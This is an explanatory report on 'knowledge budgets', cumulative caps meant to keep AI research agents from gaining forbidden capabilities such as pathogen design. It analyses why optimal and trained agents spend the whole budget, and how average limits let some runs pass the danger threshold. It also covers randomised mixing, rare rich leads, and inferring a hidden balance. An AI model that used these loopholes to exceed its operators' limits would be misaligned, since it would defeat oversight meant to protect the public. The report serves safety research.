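# Why research agents under a knowledge budget spend all of it, and what could stop them

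## What is a knowledge budget for a research agent?

A knowledge budget is a cap on how much an AI research agent may learn in total towards a forbidden capability, which is something its operators have decided it must never become able to do or enable. The standard example is designing a novel pathogen. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the knowledge behind gene therapy can also be used to engineer pathogens, but an operator who wants useful biology from the agent can hardly ban the whole subject. The operator can instead put a number on how far each piece of research moves the agent towards the forbidden capability, keep a running total, and refuse any work that would take the total past a set limit.

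### What research agents can do

The research agents in this report are programs built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an autonomous research agent if it carries out at least one stage of research and selects its own next action within that stage. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind require more of what they call an AI scientist, which must generate hypotheses, plan experiments and run the work from end to end with minimal human supervision. Attempts to automate research predate large language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) identifies Adam, a yeast genetics robot that King and colleagues first described in 2004, as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own experiments.

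Most of the recent numbers come from the companies that build these systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, reports that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Rates differed widely between kinds of work, at 79% for monitoring a model's training run and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. Campbell (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. According to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), "leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise.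 The share was below 1% in February. Claude itself rated the work, and Anthropic found none in its sample that Claude did with full autonomy.

The nearest thing to an outside check is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its central estimate, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the scores of Anthropic's models on a capability index have grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with human researchers still in control of the process. Readers can verify little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI speeds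 up the company's research but finds it hard to say by how much. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to in the near future. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on techtrenches.dev, quotes this passage with open scepticism about his motives. All these claims concern research on AI itself. Agents in biology or chemistry, where experiments are slow and physical, may well be further behind.

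### Why checking each step is not enough

The obvious way to keep an agent from a forbidden capability is to inspect each action and refuse the dangerous ones. Tomašev and colleagues propose such a rule for laboratories that take orders from AI agents over the internet. When an agent submits a genetic sequence for synthesis, an independent overseer predicts the product's structure and function, and the laboratory halts the order if the predicted risk is too high. This makes sense for a physical product, because the dangerous object has to pass the checkpoint whole.

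Findings that are each harmless enough to permit can together give an agent a capability that none gives alone.

King's history of the field includes a benign example of the same mechanism. In 1986 Don Swanson formed a new medical hypothesis by connecting published evidence about fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation in the fingers and toes. No publication had directly linked fish oil to the syndrome. A censor who tried to suppress that link by reading the papers one by one and removing any that stated it would have removed nothing, and Swanson would still have found it.

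Limiting the knowledge gained in each step does not limit the total. Suppose that 80 units of relevant knowledge put the forbidden capability within reach, and that a reviewer refuses any step worth more than 10 units. Twelve steps of 7 units each all pass review, and the agent ends up with 84. A stricter cap of 1 unit per step only means that the agent needs 80 steps, which is not many for a program that works around the clock.

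A competent reviewer would judge each step in light of what the agent already knows, and that would close the gap. To do this, the reviewer has to remember all the earlier steps and weigh the new one against their sum, which means applying a cumulative rule, even if it is officially called something else.

### Charges, the ledger and the limit

The cumulative rule needs some vocabulary. Each research step carries a charge, the number of units it adds to the account. The ledger is the running account of those charges. After n steps it stands at

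c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where c₁ is the charge for the first step and so on. The limit, B, is the highest total that the rules allow the ledger to reach, and the slack is the part of the budget still unspent, the limit minus the ledger. If B is 60 and the ledger stands at 50, the slack is 10. The agent may take a step with a charge of 10 and may not take one with a charge of 14, even though it took a step of 15 last week without objection from anyone.

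Software of this form already exists for computing resources. *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for agents that do AI research, gives each agent a budget of these resources. Its services check the remaining budget before running each call and deduct what the call used once the work completes. When the budget runs out, any training run in progress stops, and the agent can take no further action that draws on the budget. The agent can check its balance at any time, so deciding how to spend the budget becomes part of its research problem.

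Most of this carries over to knowledge, with two exceptions. First, computing time is easy to measure, but measuring progress towards a forbidden capability is a hard problem. Second, the operator must estimate how much of the knowledge budget a step will use before the agent takes it, without knowing what it will reveal. *RSIGym* can let a training run start, track its cost and stop it when the money runs out. An experiment, however, may yield its whole result at once, and stopping it afterwards doesn't remove what the agent has learned. Some error in the estimates is unavoidable, because an experiment with a fully predictable result would seldom be worth running.

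A knowledge ledger also requires good records of what the agent has read, tried and concluded. Tomašev and colleagues sketch a tamper-proof log that would record each time an agent retrieves or builds on an earlier hypothesis, so that the people and machines that contributed can receive credit and royalties. The same log could be used to record charges in a knowledge ledger, though they do not suggest this. Publicly available records are much less complete, although operators can keep better records than they publish. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% had public random seeds or execution traces, which an outsider needs to reproduce a run.

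### The stock, the ledger and the threshold

The stock, K, is the knowledge towards the forbidden capability that the agent holds at a given time. The ledger is somebody's record of that knowledge and can be wrong, so when it stands at 50, the agent may not know 50 units' worth.

The ledger can differ from the agent's actual stock of knowledge for several reasons. An agent built on a language model brings relevant knowledge from training, which a ledger that starts at zero omits. The operator may set a charge too low. Two findings may also be worth more together than the sum of their charges, even if each charge is correct on its own. Suppose the budget is 60 units and the ledger stands at 50, but the agent brought 5 units from training and the operator undercharged it by 7. The stock is then 62. If the agent spends its last 10 units and the operator charges correctly for them, the ledger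 reads 60, which complies with the budget, but the stock is 72.

Whether 72 is dangerous depends on the threshold, T, the true amount of relevant knowledge at which the forbidden capability is within reach. Like the stock, T has a true value that nobody can look up. People choose the limit and will naturally try to set it below T, but they can only estimate T. Calling the limit "the danger level" hides the fact that it is based on an estimate.

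The threshold T can also change without the agent learning anything. Tomašev and colleagues observe that tacit knowledge, the unwritten laboratory skill that takes years to acquire, has historically been one of the main barriers to misuse, and that AI scientists connected to automated laboratories may let people get around it. Access to such a laboratory lowers T. An agent with 62 units might be safely short of the capability one day and have it the next, with no new entry in the ledger.

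Compliance means that the ledger is at or below the limit B, and safety from the forbidden capability means that the stock K is below the threshold T. Compliance ensures safety only when the ledger tracks K closely and B is far enough below T to cover the remaining error.

### How much has been written on this

No paper appears to discuss knowledge budgets by that name, and no laboratory is known to use one. The closest published work is *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), by Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer. Luuk divides an agent's power to affect the world into intelligence, knowledge and control, where control is the set of actions the agent can take. In Luuk's account, catastrophe requires, among other things, that knowledge reach a sufficient level K*, which corresponds to the threshold T here.

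Luuk's remedy is different, however. He would keep the agent's starting knowledge below K* by curating its training data and compartmentalising what it can look up. To limit what the agent learns later, he relies mainly on the slowness of physical experiments, along with sandboxes and limits on how fast an agent may probe other systems. His scheme does not include a running total of what the agent has learned.

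Luuk's simulations of agents searching for discoveries give this remedy uneven support. A perfect searcher that began with 10% of the relevant knowledge needed 902 units of time when each test was slow, as in a laboratory, but only 9.4 when each test was fast, as in software. A slightly weaker searcher that began with 70% of the knowledge, also with fast tests, took 12 or 13 steps. The scenarios differ in more than starting knowledge, so the comparison is loose, but these figures suggest that slow tests cause much more of the delay than initial ignorance does. Luuk notes that the model omits, among other things, combining earlier results and creating knowledge by reasoning alone, which are the processes a cumulative limit is meant to control.

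Any analysis of knowledge budgets therefore has to draw on other fields. Constrained reinforcement learning, which studies how agents learn to maximise a reward while keeping some other quantity within a limit, supplies the theory of how an agent behaves under a cap. Privacy accounting deals with adding up many small disclosures. Capability evaluation offers ways to estimate what an agent can do, and regulators have long experience with limits on things that accumulate. The case for or against knowledge budgets depends on how well these ideas work together, which is weaker evidence than direct tests would give.

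### The model and the running example

The standard model of an agent under a cumulative cap is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. In the ordinary, unconstrained version an agent finds itself in some state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, over and over. A policy is a rule for choosing the action in each state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. The constrained version attaches a cost to each action as well, and admits only policies that keep the total cost within a limit:

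maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N] subject to c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N ≤ B

Here E is the expected value, r is the reward of each step, c is its cost, and N is the number of steps. For a knowledge budget, the reward is research value, the cost is the charge, and B is the limit. Textbook versions usually cap the expected total cost, which allows some runs to exceed B as long as others fall short of it. That would be inappropriate when the knowledge concerns pathogens, so the cap here applies to every run.

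Costs appear only in the constraint, not in the quantity the agent maximises. The agent therefore gains nothing by leaving budget unspent, and the best policy will usually spend all of it. The model describes an ideal maximiser, and present agents can fall well short of one. In the two trial projects of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), both agents stopped with less than half of their budget for model calls spent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. The study attributes this to the agents' poor sense of how much they can do in an hour, so it should not be read as restraint.

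One example will serve throughout. Let the value of the agent's research depend on its stock of relevant knowledge according to

R(K) = 12K − 0.06K²

with the threshold T at 80 and the limit B at 60. The stock starts at zero, and the ledger matches it exactly unless the text says otherwise. The units are invented. Nobody has measured a threshold of 80 anything, and the example can show only how the logic runs, never how large an effect would be in practice.

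In the formula, each unit of knowledge adds less research value than the one before. The first unit adds almost 12. At K = 60 the total value is 504 and the next unit adds a little under 5; at K = 80 the total is 576. The value peaks at 600 when K = 100, and beyond that point more work in the same area does the research more harm than good, for example by crowding out better projects. Because the peak lies above the threshold of 80, an agent with no limit would cross the threshold on its way to 100 simply by doing its job, even if it had no interest in pathogens. The limit of 60 prevents that, but it reduces the research value by at least 96 units.

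## Why does the best policy spend the whole budget?

In the running example, the agent stops at a stock of exactly 60 because that brings a total value of 504, while stopping at 50 would bring only 450. The choice is easy because the agent decides only how much to learn. A real research agent also has to choose between projects without knowing what each will reveal. A short proof shows that the best plan for this harder problem still usually reaches the limit.

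### The boundary theorem

*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves the result for any CMDP with finitely many states and actions. The limit applies to the expected total cost, as in the textbook model. Suppose at least one policy keeps within the limit, and every policy that would be best without the limit breaks it. Then every policy that is best under the limit has an expected total cost exactly equal to the limit.

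The proof blends two policies. Any policy determines how often, on average, the agent will be in each state and take each action there. The expected total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action, and the expected total cost is the same sum with costs in place of rewards. So if the frequencies are a fifth of the way from one policy's to another's, the expected reward and cost are too. Some policy always produces these in-between frequencies. For example, the agent could toss a weighted coin before it starts and then follow one policy or the other throughout.

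The argument then runs by contradiction:

1. Suppose that P is a best policy under the limit and that its expected cost is below B. Let Q be a policy that is best when there is no limit. By assumption, Q costs more than B.
2. Q earns strictly more than P. It cannot earn less, since nothing beats it. If it earned the same, P would also be best without the limit while keeping within it, and the assumption rules that out.
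3. Let the agent follow Q with a small probability λ and P otherwise. The expected cost of this blend stays within the limit as long as λ is at most (B − cost of P) / (cost of Q − cost of P). This number is above zero because P has slack.
4. The blend earns more than P, since it sometimes follows Q. So a permitted policy beats P, and P was not the best.

In the running example, suppose P stops at 50, for a value of 450, and Q goes on to 100, for a value of 600. The largest permitted λ is 10/50, or 0.2. An agent that follows Q a fifth of the time and P otherwise has an average stock of 60 and an average value of 480. A steady stock of 60 would be better still, but 480 is already more than 450, so always stopping at 50 is not the best policy.

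Fan and colleagues call this a well-known property and take the underlying method from Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The method chooses the frequencies instead of the policy, which turns the problem into a linear program, the maximisation of a linear quantity over a region with flat sides. The budget removes part of that region. If all the best points are in the removed part, the best remaining points lie on the cut, where the whole budget is spent.

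The proof doesn't depend on what the cost stands for. However, Fan and colleagues discount future costs. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a unit learned at step 100 counts as only about 0.37 of a unit, but it should count in full in a knowledge ledger. The proof still works for a run with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, because it needs only the blending.

The theorem also concerns the best of all policies that choose an action from the current state, but a neural network can represent only some of these policies. Fan and colleagues show that the result still holds if the network can represent a policy as good as the true optimum. Otherwise, the best policy it can represent may leave some of the budget unspent, and training may not find even that policy. Only experiments can show how close trained agents come to the theorem's ideal agent.

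### The shadow price

A policy need not be optimal for its slack to have a value. Fan and colleagues also work out what happens when a policy that sits a little below the limit moves slightly towards it. If the change that raises cost also raises reward, then spending a fraction β of the slack increases the reward by approximately

β × slack × reward gained per unit of extra cost

At a stock of 50, the slack is 10 and the next unit of knowledge is worth 12 − 0.12 × 50 = 6. Spending half the slack should therefore gain about 5 × 6 = 30. The true gain is 28.5 because each unit is worth slightly less than the one before. The formula is reliable only when the slack is small. If using more of the budget brings no extra reward, the slack is worth nothing.

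Fan and colleagues regard unspent budget as a defect of existing methods. Their own algorithm pushes a policy towards the limit from either side, and they rate algorithms partly by how close to the limit they end up. This makes sense when the designer is content for a policy to use the whole budget. But when a knowledge limit is set near an uncertain threshold, an operator might well prefer an algorithm that leaves some of the budget unspent, even though Fan and colleagues would rate it lower for doing so.

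The standard way to calculate the value of extra budget is to replace the limit with a price. One looks for the price per unit, λ, at which the agent would stop at the limit of its own accord. The tool for this is the Lagrangian, which subtracts from the research value a payment for every unit above the limit and refunds one for every unit below it:

L(K, λ) = R(K) − λ(K − B)

At the best stock, one more unit must bring in exactly what it costs, so 12 − 0.12K = λ. The stock may not exceed 60, and the price may not be negative. Finally, the price multiplied by the slack must be zero:

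λ(B − K) = 0

This last condition, complementary slackness, means that a budget can have slack or a positive Lagrange multiplier, but never both. If the multiplier were zero, the agent would choose K = 100, which exceeds the budget of 60. So the multiplier is positive, which means the slack is zero and K = 60. The multiplier is then 12 − 0.12 × 60 = 4.8.

This is the shadow price, the rate at which extra budget adds research value at a given budget limit. It slightly overstates the gain from a whole extra unit. Raising the limit from 60 to 61 adds 4.74 to the research value.

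*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) sets out the same conditions for decision processes with many steps. A policy that satisfies them maximises, at each step, the ordinary reward plus the constraint's Lagrange multiplier times the step's contribution to meeting the constraint. For problems with a limit on expected total cost, Altman proved that the linear programs for the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version have the same optimal value under appropriate conditions.

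Other limits in the running example give the following results.

| Limit | Stock the agent chooses | Slack | Research value | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 384 | 7.2 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 504 | 4.8 |
| 80 | 80 | 0 | 576 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| 120 | 100 | 20 | 600 | 0 |

The shadow price rises as the limit tightens. If an operator cuts the limit from 60 to 40 as a precaution, the agent stands to gain 50% more from any relaxation.

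Replacing the limit with a penalty of 4.8 per unit would also make the agent stop at 60, but only while the operator's estimate of the research value is right. Suppose a new line of work doubles the value of every unit. Under the penalty, the agent now continues until 24 − 0.24K = 4.8, which is at K = 80, the threshold. Under a limit of 60, it still stops at 60, and the shadow price doubles to 9.6. A limit is better when the danger depends on the quantity, because it fixes the quantity and lets the shadow price change.

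### What a limit on the average permits

An operator who limits the expected value of K controls only its average over many runs. Suppose the agent stops at K = 40 in two thirds of its runs and continues to K = 100 in the other third. The average equals the limit of 60, so the agent complies even though it passes the threshold of 80 in a third of its runs.

In the running example, the agent has no reason to mix high and low runs this way. Suppose one run in three goes to 100 and the other two stop at 40. Compared with stopping at 60 every time, the high run gains 96 and each low run loses 120, so the average value falls from 504 to 456. The mixture does worse because each unit of knowledge adds less value than the last.

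Research value need not behave that way. Work on a hard problem may yield little until the problem is solved, and then a great deal at once. If a breakthrough at K = 100 raised the value there from 600 to above 744, and the rest of the curve stayed the same, the mixture would beat a steady 60. In general, mixing is better whenever the straight line between two points on the value curve, one on each side of the limit, passes above the curve at the limit. An agent that maximises expected value under an average limit would then stay below the limit in most runs and exceed it in a few.

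The agent would not have to randomise much to do this. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that when the limits are on long-run averages, some optimal policy randomises in no more states than there are limits. With one limit, the agent therefore needs to randomise in at most one state.

Chance events can take the place of the coin. Chong and colleagues give the example of a person who may win a lottery and wants to limit the expected share of time spent broke to 0.3. If the chance of winning is below 1 in 11, the best policy is for the winner to squander the money, because winners are so rare that what they do afterwards hardly changes the average. For a research agent, the equivalent would be a run that finds an unusually rich lead. If forty runs stop at 59 units, one more run can go to 100 and the average over all 41 is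 still 60.

An average limit can also be too strict. Chong and colleagues discuss an example by Haviv in which a process must spend no more than 12.5% of its time, in expectation, in certain bad states. With probability one half, it is forced into a region where it spends 20% of its time in those states. Otherwise, it can choose an option that pays $20 per step and puts it in bad states 10% of the time, or one that pays $10 and does so less often. The $20 option meets the limit by itself, but the overall expectation would be 15%, so the process has to take the $10 option. A research agent in the same position would have to pass up harmless work because of what it might have learned in a run that did not happen.

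Training can produce policies of this kind without anyone intending it. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots with two common methods that enforce limits on average. In a task where the robot balances a double pendulum, both methods met the limit on average, but individual runs varied widely. The resulting policies favoured performance from some starting positions and safety from others, and in some of the worst runs they behaved much like a policy trained with no limit.

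### Limits that hold in every run

When the cap must hold in every run, the coin toss in Fan and colleagues' proof doesn't work, because a blend of 50 and 100 breaks the limit whenever the coin picks 100. A more direct argument replaces it. Suppose a run is about to end with some budget left, and the agent could still take a step that adds research value and whose charge cannot exceed the remaining budget. Taking that step improves the policy and never breaks the limit. The best policy therefore never ends a run while such a step remains. In the running example, the agent can learn in small amounts and each unit up to 60 adds value, so the best policy again stops at exactly 60.

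Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, give a very small example with the same outcome. An agent can go left, which earns a reward and causes one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the run. Each run has a fixed limit on total damage. The best policy goes left until the damage reaches the limit, then goes right. Applying the limit to every run instead of to the average prevents overshooting, but the agent still uses the whole allowance, now in every run.

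To follow this policy, the agent has to remember how much damage it has taken. If it could see only its current position, it would have to go left with the same probability on every visit, and any probability above zero would lead to too much damage in some runs. Its only safe policy would be to go right immediately, which earns the least.

*Sauté RL* supplies the missing memory by adding the remaining budget balance to the state. It assigns an infinite loss to any run in which the balance falls below zero, which replaces the separate constraint and leaves an ordinary decision problem. Sootla and colleagues prove that if this problem has an optimal policy with a finite expected loss, that policy is also optimal for the original problem when the limit must hold with probability one. The policy can become more careful as the balance falls.

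In practice they use a large finite penalty, because a computer cannot train on an infinite one. They prove that the optimal values approach those of the infinite version as the penalty grows. But in the double pendulum task, very large penalties produced more outlying runs, which they attribute to numerical problems. Their method kept every test run within the limit in a simpler pendulum task, but a few runs exceeded it in a more complex navigation task. The guarantee applies to the ideal policy, which training only approximates.

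Sootla and colleagues also leave open the problem of violations during training. These violations hardly matter for a simulated pendulum. But if an agent trained with real knowledge and learned to respect a knowledge limit by repeatedly breaking it, it would learn what the limit was supposed to withhold.

In one experiment, removing the balance from the state in the double pendulum task made the policy use much less of its budget and perform much worse. It had no information about how much was left, so it spent cautiously. In the simpler task, where all runs started from nearly the same position, removing the balance made little difference because spending followed much the same course in every run. An operator could try to keep a research agent from spending its whole budget by hiding the balance, but an agent with access to its own notes could probably estimate the balance fairly well.

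Some methods that track a running total don't give this protection. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, apply the idea to tasks that continue indefinitely and have a limit on the long-run average. They replace the infinite penalty with one that grows by at most a fixed amount per unit of violation. This helps them prove that, with high probability, the total violation after T steps grows no faster than roughly the square root of T. The average violation per step soon becomes negligible, but the total can keep growing, and the total is what a limit on accumulated knowledge must control.

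A rule that ends the run once the agent overspends is also weaker than it sounds. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) compares such a rule with a limit on average spending. In its example, the budget is 0.5. A safe action uses 0.5 and leads to a reward of 0.5. A risky action uses either 0 or 1 with equal probability and leads to a reward of 0.8. The risky action uses 0.5 on average, so the average limit permits it, and the agent prefers it for its higher reward. If overspending ends the run before the reward arrives, the risky action's expected reward falls to 0.4, and the agent chooses the safe action, which still uses the whole budget.

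But the rule deters overspending only through the reward the agent loses. If the risky action led to a reward of 1.2, it would be worth 0.6 on average, and the agent would go back to taking it, overspending in half its runs. That may be acceptable when the budget is a robot's battery. Once an agent has gained knowledge, ending the run is too late, so the operator has to refuse the step in advance.

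To refuse an action in advance, the agent has to plan for the worst case. For every action, Castellano and colleagues define a minimal budget, the smallest balance with which the agent can take the action and still be certain of finishing within the limit. For each possible outcome, they add the budget it uses to the smallest balance the agent would need afterward. The minimal budget is the largest of these sums, so it depends on which outcomes are possible but not on how likely they are.

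Suppose an experiment usually has a charge of 5 but could have one of 15. An agent with a balance of 12 has to refuse it, however unlikely the higher charge is. An agent with a balance of 15 may run it, and will usually have 10 units left. If nothing else worth doing fits within those 10 units, they stay unspent. Uncertain charges can therefore leave some of the budget unused when the actual charge is low, though the agent would have used it if it could.

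In some situations no policy is safe. Haviv's process has an even chance of entering the region with the 20% rate whatever the agent does, so no policy can keep every run below 12.5%. Chong and colleagues recommend applying constraints only to the consequences of decisions, which would exempt that region. This is reasonable if the aim is to judge the agent's choices fairly, but it would be a poor rule for pathogen research, where the threshold is the same whether the agent crosses it by choice or by accident. If every first step might take the agent past the limit, the operator should not start the run.

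### When the best policy leaves budget unspent

The simplest exception is a limit higher than the agent would ever use. With a limit of 120 in the running example, the agent stops at 100 and leaves 20 units unspent, because further work would reduce the value of its research. Other constraints can have the same effect, so an agent that learns one unit a day and has 50 days will finish at 50. In both cases the policy that is best without the limit also complies with it, so the theorem does not apply. This is little reassurance, because such a limit doesn't change what the agent does. In the running example, it would have to be above 100, far beyond the threshold of 80.

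If research value rises until K = 55 and then stays flat, the agent is indifferent between all stocks from 55 to 60, and the theory does not determine which it will choose. The theorem's assumption fails here too, because an agent that stops at 55 does as well as any agent could without a limit. But if each unit beyond 55 added even 0.001 to research value, the best policy would again be to reach exactly 60.

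Indivisible projects can leave much more slack. Suppose the limit is 60 and the agent can choose among three projects, each of which it must do in full or not at all:

| Project | Research value | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 25 |
| B | 30 | 20 |
| C | 24 | 20 |

All three would carry a charge of 65, which exceeds the budget of 60. The best pair is A and B, with a value of 70 and a charge of 45. The remaining 15 units are not enough for C, which has a charge of 20.

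The agent leaves a quarter of the budget unspent because C doesn't fit in what remains. This could be mistaken for restraint, especially since the shadow price is zero, meaning that one more unit of budget would gain the agent nothing. If the operator raised the limit by 5, the agent would add C and spend everything. It would also use the existing slack for any worthwhile project with a charge of 15 or less. Many research projects can be cut down to a pilot study or a partial analysis, and the more finely the agent can divide its work, the less budget it will leave unspent.

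Under an average limit even this exception disappears, because the agent can again choose between plans at random. It could carry out all three projects in three quarters of its runs and only A and B in the rest. The average charge would be exactly 60, although three quarters of the runs would end at 65, and the average value would rise from 70 to 88.

When projects are indivisible, small changes in the accounts can matter a lot. Chen and colleagues describe an agent with three options that would use slightly less than, exactly, and slightly more than its remaining budget, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively. A tiny change in the balance can change which option is best. In the example with A, B and C, an agent with 15 units unspent would gain 24 in research value if a reassessment found that it had been charged 5 units too much.

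## Do trained agents actually run up to their limits?

The boundary theorem describes the best possible policy, which training may not find. In experiments with simulated robots, trained policies often finish close to their limit, but some finish far below it and others above it. There are fewer experiments on language-model agents, and those experiments set budgets for tokens, money or risky actions, not hazardous knowledge.

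### The standard test

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning usually test their methods on simulated robots. In a navigation task, the robot earns reward for reaching a goal and incurs a cost when it enters a hazardous area. In a locomotion task, it earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost when it moves too fast. Many papers take these tasks from a collection called Safety Gymnasium and set the limit at a total cost of 25 per episode (one complete attempt at the task).

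In *CRAX* (2026), a newer collection of tasks, the charge for breaking a speed limit is fixed, but the charge for entering a hazardous area can grow as the robot goes further in. If each step of speeding adds one unit, a charge limit of 25 allows an average of 25 such steps per episode.

These tests meet all the theorem's conditions, including that finishing below the limit earns no reward. They differ from a knowledge budget because the limit applies only to the average over episodes. The account also resets to zero each episode, whereas a research agent keeps what it has learned.

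### Final costs against a limit of 25

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compares its own method, also called CSPO, with eleven others on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks. The table gives the final cost for six of the methods. Each figure is an average over the last 100 rounds of training in five runs, leaving out the highest and lowest quarter of results. PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID adjust a weight on cost during training, much like the shadow price. C-TRPO and IPO use barriers that resist movement towards the limit, and EPO uses a penalty whose strength is set by a separate network.

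| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lag | CPPO-PID | C-TRPO | IPO | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 24.5 | 24.3 | 25.3 | 18.0 | 26.6 | 13.9 |
| Humanoid | 18.0 | 25.5 | 26.4 | 15.9 | 30.4 | 13.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 15.5 | 24.6 | 24.2 | 15.3 | 23.8 | 10.9 |
| Hopper | 7.1 | 22.6 | 21.4 | 23.2 | 27.1 | 12.1 |
| Swimmer | 4.8 | 30.5 | 24.7 | 16.5 | 25.6 | 19.2 |
| CarButton | 23.4 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 34.8 | 34.7 | 24.2 |
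| CarGoal | 24.0 | 26.8 | 24.6 | 28.3 | 27.1 | 25.2 |
| PointButton | 24.4 | 24.1 | 24.0 | 28.9 | 28.6 | 24.3 |
| PointGoal | 23.7 | 22.0 | 25.1 | 24.8 | 27.5 | 24.6 |

Of these 54 results, 31 are within 10% of the limit, 15 are more than 10% below it and 8 are more than 10% above it. Of the 15 low results, 14 are in the five locomotion tasks, from Ant to Swimmer. In the four navigation tasks, 17 of the 24 results are within 10% of the limit, 6 are more than 10% above it, and only PPO-Lag's 22.0 on PointGoal is more than 10% below it.

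How close an agent gets to its limit depends as much on the method as on the task. PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID finish within 10% of the limit on seven tasks each. EPO uses about half its budget on four of the locomotion tasks and nearly all of it on the navigation tasks. C-TRPO stays well below the limit on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah but exceeds it by almost 40% on CarButton.

*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) reports a similar comparison on eight tasks, again with a cost limit of 25. The paper's own method, C3PO, finished with a cost of 1.2 on Humanoid and 5.0 on RacecarCircle, but 37.9 on PointGoal and 53.4 on CarButton. In both comparisons, C-TRPO finished below the limit on Humanoid and above it on CarButton. But PPO-Lag's cost on Hopper was 22.6 for Belouadah and colleagues and 38.8 ± 36.4 for Milosevic and colleagues, so any single figure partly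 reflects implementation and luck.

Current methods often cannot meet tight limits. *OmniPiano* (2026) trained simulated robot hands to play the piano under motor power limits ranging from 4.32 to 144. After five million training steps, both methods tested exceeded the strictest limit.

### What happens when the limit changes

A robot might end with a cost close to 25 even without the limit, so a better test of the limit's effect is to change it and see whether the cost changes too. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) did this with PPOSaute, a version of the method in *Sauté RL* that shows the policy its remaining balance. Lowering the limit from 25 to 5 reduced the average cost in all 22 tasks. PPOSaute met the lower limit in five of the six locomotion tasks but in none of the 16 navigation tasks.

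On Ant, the policy with a limit of 25 used 17.5 units and earned a return of 2,711. With a limit of 5, it used 3.9 units and earned 2,704, a difference well within measurement uncertainty. On HalfCheetah, the lower limit reduced use from 17.1 to 3.7 units and return by less than 2%. The larger budget barely improved return, but the policy still used about 70% of it because nothing in its training favoured using less.

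A research agent could likewise spend the last of its budget for almost no gain, even though its operator would rather give up that gain to keep the agent further from the threshold.

### Slack as a defect

Fan and colleagues compared their boundary-seeking method with two existing methods, CRPO and ESPO, on SafetyPointGoal1, a navigation task of the kind described above. CRPO improves reward while the policy is within the limit and reduces cost when it is not. ESPO combines the directions that would improve reward and reduce cost into one update. The boundary-seeking method kept its cost near the limit and earned the highest reward, while the costs of CRPO and ESPO settled well below it.

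One part of its update improves reward in directions that leave cost unchanged, and the other moves cost towards the limit in proportion to the remaining distance. Fan and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and suitably shrinking steps, this distance goes to zero. The practical version estimates the distance from samples and has no such guarantee.

The experiment covers one task, and Fan and colleagues caution that it does not establish a general ranking of methods. Such slack is not typical of navigation either. On PointGoal, none of the six methods in the table finished more than 12% below the limit.

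The slack that CRPO and ESPO left shows that trained agents need not behave as the boundary theorem predicts. But neither method left it as a deliberate safety margin. CRPO only checks whether the policy is within the limit, not how much slack it has. Belouadah and colleagues describe another problem with methods that learn a penalty on budget use. The penalty reacts late, so it can still be rising after use has fallen, which makes the policy too cautious. When the penalty lags in the other direction, the policy exceeds the limit. An operator who relied on this kind of error for safety would get slack on some tasks and violations on others.

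The boundary-seeking method's update also includes a part that raises cost whether or not this increases reward, which would be dangerous under a knowledge budget. If the limit in the running example were 120, an ordinary maximiser would stop at 100, where the value is 600. Because the agent has only one quantity to choose, the boundary-seeking update can't improve reward without changing cost, so it would push the agent on to 120, where the value is only 576. The extra 20 units of near-forbidden knowledge would make the agent's research worse. Before using the method, a designer would have to check that reward and cost rise together.

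The usual way of comparing methods also favours spending. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first checks which methods meet the cost limit, then compares reward among those that do. Belouadah and colleagues and Milosevic and colleagues use the same rule to choose which results to highlight. With a limit of 25, a policy with a return of 100 and a cost of 24.9 beats one with a return of 99 and a cost of 5. The check uses average cost, so a method can pass despite considerable overspending. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons*, AS-SAC passes with an average cost of 23.3, but with a spread of 11.4 either side.

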